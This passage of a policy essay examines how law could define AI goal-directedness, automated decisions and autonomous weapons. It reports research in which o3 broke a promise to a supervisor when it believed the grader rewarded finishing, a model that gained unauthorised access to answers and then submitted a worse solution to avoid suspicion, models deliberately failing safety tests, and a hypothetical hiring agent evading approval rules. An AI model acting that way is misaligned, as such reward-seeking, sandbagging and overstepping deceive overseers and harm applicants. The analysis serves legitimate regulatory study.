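A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten gets the same goal-directedness score as one that seeks it just as often, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign on the score could mark avoidance.

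Scores also grow with the number of decisions. A mouse that faces ten separate choices of this kind and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 1.9 nats, far more than a mouse that makes a single choice perfectly. A legislature therefore couldn't set a threshold in nats without also specifying the task. Dividing by the highest possible score would remove this effect, but scores would still depend on how difficult the task is. When MacDermott and colleagues made a task easier by enlarging the target area in a small simulated world, even perfect behaviour scored lower, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of pursuing a goal.

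The greatest limitation for legal purposes is that the evaluator must supply the candidate goal. MacDermott and colleagues offer a version of their measure that searches a whole class of goals, which would help someone who suspects that a recommender system is influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The evaluator still has to choose the class, or at least the features of the world that the goal may concern, so a system strongly directed at something nobody thought to include may get a misleadingly low score. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way can also get the top score if the goal supplied is to take exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces.

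The evaluator must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so the logs of an accident would not be enough. For large systems, the calculation may be infeasible.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three goals. Goals are even harder to identify when agents interact. If two mice compete, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and a model of what each mouse thinks the other will do soon becomes too large to compute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether something is an agent depends on prior choices, such as where the system ends and its environment begins. *Agents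 and Devices* (2018) gives a probability that a system is an agent, which varies with the observer's background knowledge and biases.

This objection matters less in law than in science, because a statute can make the choices for everyone. The AI Act already requires providers to state an intended purpose. Inspectors could all use that purpose as the candidate goal and test how well it predicts the system's behaviour. But this test would not identify goals that the provider never stated, which are the main reason to want a measure.

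### The agent that ran past the coin

A goal attributed to an AI system can fit all the evidence and still be wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Researchers rewarded an AI agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, missing the coin.

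Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. More varied training reduces it. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This approach depends on knowing which feature of the environment to vary.

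On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so MEG would give both goals the same score. An evaluator could tell them apart only by moving the coin. The difficulty is general, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict what a system will do in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone.

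A warehouse robot could have the same fault if its developers rewarded it for fetching parcels that always lay at the end of an aisle, and it learned to drive to the end of the aisle instead. Most of the legal wording discussed so far would not distinguish this robot from one that had learned to fetch parcels. "Explicit or implicit objectives" and "human-defined objectives" each cover both robots. A provider required to document what the robot is "designed to optimise for" could truthfully write "parcels" in either case.

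Legal wording about results handles this case better, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what the robot was trying to do. The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The robot lacks that ability once the parcels move, although a tester will find this only by moving them. The Digital Omnibus's test of a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" would also cover the fault if it applied to such products, because the robot drives to the end of the aisle every time.

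### Experiments on language models

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the second cause. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as a fraction:

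GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

A model scores 0.75 if its towers average 16.5 cm, when random choice would produce towers of 15 cm and full use of its abilities would produce 17 cm. A weak model can score 1 by fully using the abilities it has.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, using a simulated world of three to five blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure any number of times. In other tasks the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one of these, random passages from Wikipedia interrupted the model and some of its actions went wrong. The researchers also tested each component skill on its own, with 30 runs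 for each model and number of blocks. They used those results to simulate how well the model would do if it applied the same skill to the whole task.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still fell short. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

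These models are now old, and the team could not systematically test reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal given in the prompt. If training had taught a model to keep its answers short, it might score low on building towers even though it consistently pursued brevity.

A model may also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a marked square. In mazes with a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games described in its training data.

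The team then trained a decoder to reconstruct the model's picture of a maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Anyone who judged the model by its moves alone would have underestimated how goal-directed it was, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that evaluators must also look inside models. A court should be cautious about such evidence for now, because the decoder identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, and in preliminary experiments the team could change the model's choices only by altering every layer of the network at once.

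The experiment closest to a regulator's concerns tested for a goal that developers do not want. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers intend. As with the coin and the end of the level, the two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two goals apart by changing what the model believed.

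The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate such descriptions. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. The team ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

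| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A separate comparison measured how far models adopted a coding style because the grader supposedly liked it. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on its tests. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

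This method resembles the mouse experiment because the researchers change what the model believes its actions will cause and see whether it acts differently. It produces much better evidence of an unwanted goal than a provider's statement. But the evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Someone also had to suspect in advance that the model was trying to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they did not test might influence the model more, and that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

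### What a regulator or a court could do with a score

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) designed a scale specifically for governance. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (persistence over time) and coherence, and average the scores. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system gets 0 for purpose if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context. An average of 3.0 puts a system in the second-highest of five levels, and 3.6 puts it in the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, which might justify requiring a lawyer to approve key clauses.

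Two systems with the same average may need quite different safeguards. A system that scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 averages 3.0, even if the zero is for foresight, and so does one that scores 3 throughout. Chiappetta and Mahari call the thresholds provisional and the scale unvalidated, and they have yet to show that different evaluators would give the same system the same score. These gaps in testing are acceptable for an internal review, but they would be a serious weakness if a score of 3.0 instead of 2.9 subjected a product to heavy duties, because the provider would hire its own evaluator and appeal.

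*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a condition that a system must meet to be an agent, though meeting it does not prove that the system is one. Legislators could use such a condition to exempt simple products that fail it, but not to identify the systems that need the most control.

Any score also depends on the test environment. The CoinRun agent seems to work perfectly until someone moves the coin, and Højmark and colleagues found a weaker trend in some coding environments than in others. A regulator could publish a standard set of tests to make scores comparable, but developers would then train their models on similar tasks. If the regulator kept the tests secret, companies would find it harder to check results they disputed.

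Goal-directedness is harder to measure in models that recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly in the prompt, some models identified it as a trap and sided with users or the company's leadership, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that choice. This is partly why the team instilled beliefs through training, but they are unsure that this will keep working, since more capable models may notice the change. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. A threshold for goal-directedness assumes that a low score means a low level of goal-directedness, but a low score from a model like that might mean a high level.

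Courts also usually need to know why a system did one thing on one occasion, but all these measures describe behaviour over many runs. Intervention is the most promising method for this. If the maker of the drone that destroyed the farmer's tractor had kept the exact software and sensor data, an expert could rerun the attack in a simulator, change one feature of the tractor at a time, and find which one led the drone to treat it as an armoured vehicle. This could help to show that the error was reproducible and that the maker should have found it, but it would not settle whether the maker or the operator is responsible for it.

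None of these measures is ready to be used in deciding which systems a statute covers, and there are good reasons to leave goal-directedness out of statutes even if the measures improve. A person harmed by a system is no better off if the system had no goal. Colorado's law on automated decisions already depends on effects, and definitions based on what a weapon "can" do, such as the Pentagon's and the CCW chair's, can also be applied without a theory of goals.

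Low goal-directedness doesn't show that a system is safe either. The models that measured their blocks too few times were less goal-directed than they could have been, and a medical system that similarly stopped checking its results would be dangerous. A threshold would also encourage providers to adjust a product to score just below it.

The case against relying only on capability and effect is that rules about effects often apply only after somebody has been hurt, and capability tests miss what a system is inclined to do. The two copies of late o3 started as the same model, yet one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Concealment is a problem for capability tests too, since, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with misaligned goals might fail a safety test on purpose.

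On balance, legislators would do better to base definitions and thresholds on capability and effect, and to use tests of goal-directedness as evidence within the duties that follow. A law could require the developer of a powerful model to test whether the model's behaviour changes when it believes that different conduct will earn a reward, and to give the regulator the method and results. The developer is the obvious party to run this test because it requires retraining the model. Højmark and colleagues did so 36 times for each version of o3 in their coding-style experiments alone. An outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

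## When a system counts as deciding

Whether a law on automated decisions applies depends mainly on the decision's effects, not on whether the system has goals. These laws apply when an organisation uses an output about a person, such as a credit score or a place in a ranking, in a decision that matters enough to that person. Most also apply only if people played too small a part in the decision. When these conditions are met, the person gains rights, typically to notice, an explanation or human review. Who is protected therefore depends on what "decide" means and how much human involvement takes a decision outside the law. A rejected applicant may have no protection if an employee looked at the file first, even if the employee simply copied the system's answer.

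These laws rarely make the machine the subject of the verb. The Pentagon's directive describes weapons that "select", but laws on automated decisions describe companies that base decisions on processing or use technology to replace human judgement. This wording does not credit the machine with agency, but it creates the opposite temptation to the one in the drone example. An employer's lawyer would like to say that a person made the choice, because the law might then not apply.

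### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

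The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

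The Court of Justice interpreted these provisions in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It scores how likely a person is to repay a loan by assuming they will repay about as reliably as others with similar characteristics did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

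SCHUFA argued that its score only prepared a decision, and that Article 22 could apply only to the lender. The court in Wiesbaden that heard OQ's case saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have to tell her, because it would not count as having decided anything, while the lender would have to explain but did not know how the score was calculated.

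The Court of Justice examined Article 22's three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 provides that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that treating the score as a preparatory act would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

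This reading of "decision" requires little of the system itself. The Court treated the score as a decision because of its effect on what lenders did, and did not consider whether a score weighs reasons or prefers one applicant to another. The judgment also attributes the decision to SCHUFA, which has to comply with Article 22, rather than to its software.

One weakness is that the result depends on how other companies behave. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counted as a decision only because of a factual finding about banks. The same score might not be a decision when it goes to a landlord who barely looks at it. An article on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the judgment sets no lower limit, so it is hard to say whether a score would count as a decision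 if a lender turned away 70% of low scorers. A scoring company might also ask its customers to promise in writing that they treat the score as one factor among several, although a court could disregard that promise and look at what the lenders do.

The Court returned to the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the experiments that test for goals by changing one thing at a time, but its purpose is to explain a single decision. A company that pleads trade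 secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler scoring model and a free online account for viewing scores.

### How much human involvement is enough

SCHUFA's staff did not review individual scores, so the Court did not have to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

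The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. It found that human involvement in some deactivations was little more than symbolic. Under this approach, a decision can be "solely" automated even if an employee handled the file. But the person affected rarely knows what the employee did, and the company controls most of the evidence.

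The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a second Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission and could make human intervention a formality. Member states also resisted, and an early compromise among them appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, which EDRi noted with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

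In April 2026, a second compromise kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains. Under the compromise's recital 38, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender with plenty of staff could then rely on the exception more confidently, though it would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

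The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Parliament had none on October 25 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the 2018 wording of Article 22 remains in force.

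### New York City's law and its missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. Since July 5, 2023, it has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent bias audit (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit must be less than a year old, information about it must be public, and the employer must notify candidates or employees.

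The law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this phrase much more narrowly than the ordinary meaning of "assist", which could include almost any tool that a recruiter finds useful. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

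The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American discrimination law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not prohibit a low one.

The law's main weakness is that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether it covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes. An employer can publish nothing if it concludes that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview.

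For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that the law requires, searching as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13.

The study cannot show how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their tool did not "substantially assist" anyone, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is why the study's title refers to "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

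The New York State Comptroller later audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

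These potential violations show that the city could not readily distinguish an exempt employer from a covered one that disclosed nothing, though they do not prove that employers used the definition to avoid the law. The city relied on employers' disclosures to find violations, and according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

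### Colorado and California disagree about the human reviewer

Colorado's "substantial factor" test never took effect, though descriptions of the state's law still often use the phrase. Under the 2024 AI Act, a system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one, meaning it helped with the decision and could alter the outcome. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, two months before the act was due to start (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law that replaced the act drops the duties to carry out impact assessments and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, so neither version covers earlier decisions.

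Colorado's new act keeps the term "consequential decision" for decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence". An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Under the old term, the output had to be able to alter the outcome. It must now actually affect the outcome, which may be harder for an applicant to prove.

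The Colorado definition does not require that a decision be made without human involvement. A company cannot leave the act's scope merely by adding a reviewer, because a score can influence a decision that a person makes. The company must give notice before it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the technology's role. The person affected then has a right to request "meaningful human review" by someone who has training, considers the primary evidence, can overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output".

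The right to review is weaker than that definition suggests. The company must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce the right. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally has 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), by contrast, proposed in 2023 to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. The draft it discussed in March 2024 covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning that the technology's output was a key factor in a person's decision. One objection in the comments the CPPA published was that this would regulate human decisions under a power limited to automated ones. That is a fair point about the agency's legal authority but a weaker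 one about policy, since a rejected applicant may need to know about a decisive score even if a person made the final decision.

The agency gave way, and its final regulations cover only technology that a business uses to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. The two terms therefore differ less than they seem to. The agency's board approved the regulations on July 24, 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Those rules apply only to a "significant decision", as the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* stresses, such as one about a job, a loan or housing.

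Under California's definition of "human involvement", reviewers must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets these conditions is exempt from the rules, including the duties to give notice and an explanation. The National Law Review presents human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Colorado describes a good reviewer in similar terms but lets an applicant request one after a rejection, whereas in California, involving such a reviewer before the decision is made means that the applicant gets none of the rights in these rules.

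### A recruiter who nearly always agrees

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter named Dana invites the top 20 to an interview. The person ranked 21st never hears from the company again. Dana can change the list, but over a year changes only about one name in a hundred.

Under Article 22, the rejection clearly affects the applicant enough, and the dispute would be about "solely". If Dana clicks "approve" without reading applications, the 2018 guidelines treat the decision as automated. The SCHUFA judgment offers another route if an outside firm produces the ranking and the employer draws strongly on it. It is less useful if the employer runs the software itself, because the Court's concern about circumvention arose from a score that one company produced and another used. (*Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, concerns whether the software's vendor can also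 be liable.)

In New York City, whether the law covers the tool depends on how much weight the ranking carries. The employer's written hiring policy might list the ranking as one of five equal criteria, which would keep the tool outside the law. Dana's record suggests that in practice the ranking outweighs the other four. But the employer makes the first assessment, and the applicant has no access to that record.

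Colorado is the easiest case. The ranking affects who gets an interview, so the act applies however carefully Dana works. A vendor would have a weak claim to the exemption for tools that only "organize" or "present" information for human review, because the ranking shapes the shortlist and the act lists rankings among the outputs it covers. In California, the answer depends on whether Dana really analyses the ranking and the applications.

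| Rule | Does it cover the ranking? | Fact most likely to be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, if Dana only approves the list | Whether Dana has any real influence |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if the ranking outweighs every other criterion | How much weight the ranking carries |
| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | Almost certainly | Whether the ranking affected this outcome |
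| California, compliance due January 1, 2027 | Only if Dana's review falls short | What Dana reads and analyses |

Dana's rate of agreement does not settle the disputed facts. If the software misjudges only one applicant in a hundred and Dana corrects exactly those cases, the review is excellent. If it misjudges five in a hundred, Dana is missing at least four of every five mistakes. The employer could find out which is true by planting errors, such as moving a strong candidate from 5th place to 300th, and checking whether Dana notices. This is the same method as moving the coin in CoinRun. The test would provide much better evidence than a written policy requiring recruiters to exercise independent judgement, but none of the four rules expressly requires such a test.

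Colorado's approach mostly avoids this problem in determining which decisions the act covers. But the approach is broad, so an employer that carefully reviews every application has the same duties as one that reviews none. This is a modest drawback when the duties are notice and an explanation. The same breadth would be harder to justify if the duties included a ban like Article 22's, so a legislature that wanted a ban would have good reason to keep some version of "solely".

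### Decisions spread over many small steps

A ranking at least gives lawyers something to examine. Suppose the employer replaces the ranking with a language-model agent instructed to "fill this post". The agent writes the advertisement and chooses where to place it. It asks some applicants for more details, offers some early interview slots and leaves other emails unanswered. It then sends the hiring manager summaries of three of the 400 applicants, and the manager picks one. The other 397 are no longer being considered, though the agent never scored or rejected anyone.

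The employer can truthfully say that a person made the hiring decision, but the manager considered only three of the 400 applicants, and nobody considered the other 397. Whether a human took part therefore depends on the applicant, and a court that looked only at the final choice would get the answer wrong for those 397.

Article 22 can probably cover this, because the court in SCHUFA warned against dismissing an influential step as preparation. It would still help to identify a "decision", and an unanswered email is hard to describe as one. New York City's definition fits less well because it requires a score, classification or recommendation. A court might treat the three summaries as recommendations, but an agent that only booked interviews would be harder to include. In California, the employer would point to the manager's careful reading of the three summaries as human involvement, but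 the applicants could reply that it came only after the agent had removed them.

Colorado's act is better suited to agents because it defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action". It exempts routine scheduling, administrative routing and workflow management, but only if they do not materially influence who gets the opportunity. Offering early interviews to some applicants could therefore count as a consequential decision if the later slots were worthless.

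Two gaps remain. The act exempts advertising without a similar condition, so the agent could keep many suitable people from seeing the vacancy by choosing where to advertise. The 30-day period for explaining an adverse decision starts when the company makes the decision, so an applicant who never gets an answer from the agent may have no date to count from.

A goal-directed agent could widen these gaps without anyone intending it. If the employer requires human approval for every rejection but rewards the agent for filling posts quickly, the agent may learn to leave applicants waiting instead of rejecting them, because that needs no approval. Each step would comply with the employer's rule, but applicants would in effect be rejected without human approval. This would be similar to a coding agent that rewrites its tests so that its code passes.

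Drafters could close much of the gap by applying the test to each applicant rather than to each step. A company would have to record when each applicant stopped being a realistic candidate and whether a person had considered that applicant by then. An auditor could use these records to calculate impact ratios even if the agent never produced a score. The rule would cover some accidents, such as an application lost in a spam filter, so it would need exceptions. Companies would also have to keep detailed logs of what their agents do. Colorado already requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, but its act does not specifically require a log of each step.

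## When a weapon counts as selecting and engaging a target

Choosing a military target usually takes many steps, which people and machines increasingly share. Definitions of autonomous weapons reduce these steps to two or three verbs, such as "select" and "engage". States in the CCW talks have argued for years about which verbs to use and whether to join them with "and" or "or", because the wording would determine which weapons any new rules cover. Some delegations want broad wording so that the rules cover every autonomous weapon, while others fear it would restrict weapons they already use lawfully.

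### American, Red Cross, British and Chinese definitions

The most common definition comes from the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its makers intend. A missile that could find its own targets, but that nobody means to use that way, seems to meet both definitions. The White House's deadline for updating the directive was September 3, 2026, and Sari's August working paper still cites the 2023 text.

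The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies only on what the weapon does. In 2014 it introduced the idea of critical functions, those whose automation raises legal and ethical concerns, to distinguish them from functions such as navigation and communications. Its first list was "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". A year later it merged most of these by defining "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track". On that definition, a weapon can select a target without comparing it with any alternative. Phalanx, the radar-guided naval gun, qualifies because it searches the sky, tracks an incoming missile and fires.

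British military doctrine published in 2017 required far more of an autonomous system, which had to understand "higher-level intent", meaning what its commander wants, and choose among courses of action to bring about a desired state. In 2018, the United Kingdom similarly told the CCW group that systems such as Phalanx can detect a target that fits a controller's parameters but cannot both detect and select one through their own reasoning.

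Probably no weapon then in service met the British test, but the test comes closer to describing goal-directedness than the other definitions do. A language-model agent that turned a written order into a plan of attack might satisfy it today, while Phalanx would not. By 2022 the United Kingdom had joined the United States and four other countries in a paper that referred to identification, selection and engagement instead.

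China's definition, proposed in a position paper of April 2018, was narrower still. It required a lethal autonomous weapon to have at least five characteristics: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they could neither stop nor aim, so a ban based on this list would barely restrict them. The closest match among existing weapons is the anti-personnel mine, which cannot learn but is lethal, needs no supervision, may be impossible to switch off and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

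### From "or" to "and"

The CCW group's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, listed autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of these weapons. The "or" made this very broad. Designers can automate each of the three functions or leave it to people, which gives eight combinations. The wording covers the seven that automate at least one function, whereas "and" would have covered only the one that automates all three.

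Some of these combinations hardly exist, so the numbers do not translate directly into numbers of weapons. But the choice between "and" and "or" still has a large effect on which real weapons are covered. Read literally, a definition that uses "or" covers a homing missile that automates only the last stage of an attack, and a gun that recognises aircraft but waits for a sailor to choose one and fire. A definition that uses "and" excludes both, and a manufacturer can easily escape it by handing one function back to a person.

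States have not always been consistent about the choice. A set of draft treaty articles that the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies submitted in 2023 used "and" in its preamble and "or" in its second article. The chair's drafts changed even more often:

| Text | Functions a weapon must perform |
|---|---|
| Group's report, 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement |
| Rolling text, August 28, 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
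| Rolling text, November 8, 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| Rolling text, May 12, 2025 | Select and engage |
| Rolling text, December 18, 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| Rolling text, June 5, 2026 | Identify, select and engage |
| Final report, September 4, 2026 | Identify, select and engage, with loss of life |

The phrase about support in the first rolling text could have brought in software that only recommends targets. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped it in November 2024 and proposed a compromise, "identify and/or select, and engage". This wording required a weapon to carry out the attack itself and to automate at least one of identification and selection, which covers three of the eight possible combinations of these functions. Delegations split over this in early 2025. Those who wanted a plain "and" cited the 2019 report, but Sari points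 out that the report uses "or".

In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that a system normally has to identify a target before it can select it, so "select" already included identification. Many delegations supported the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the group did not want to discuss. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify", although ten years earlier it had treated identification as part of selection.

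The text that delegations discussed on September 5, 2025 also defined identification as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a preset profile. Under that definition, a system would not have needed to understand what it had found. The next version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), kept "identify" but left out the definition.

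Restoring the verb allowed a state to argue that a weapon was not autonomous because the state's engineers had written the profiles and so had done the identifying. Sub-paragraph A of the December text ruled out this argument by providing that a weapon can still qualify as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Some delegations then worried that the text had become broad enough to cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles. In March 2026 the chair responded by adding a second sentence to sub-paragraph A. By June, that sentence excluded a system if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" themselves.

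### Paragraph 25 and the chair's understandings

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the main sentence of the report's paragraph 25. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with the engagement happening "in a way that results in loss of life", and it must be able to do all of this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

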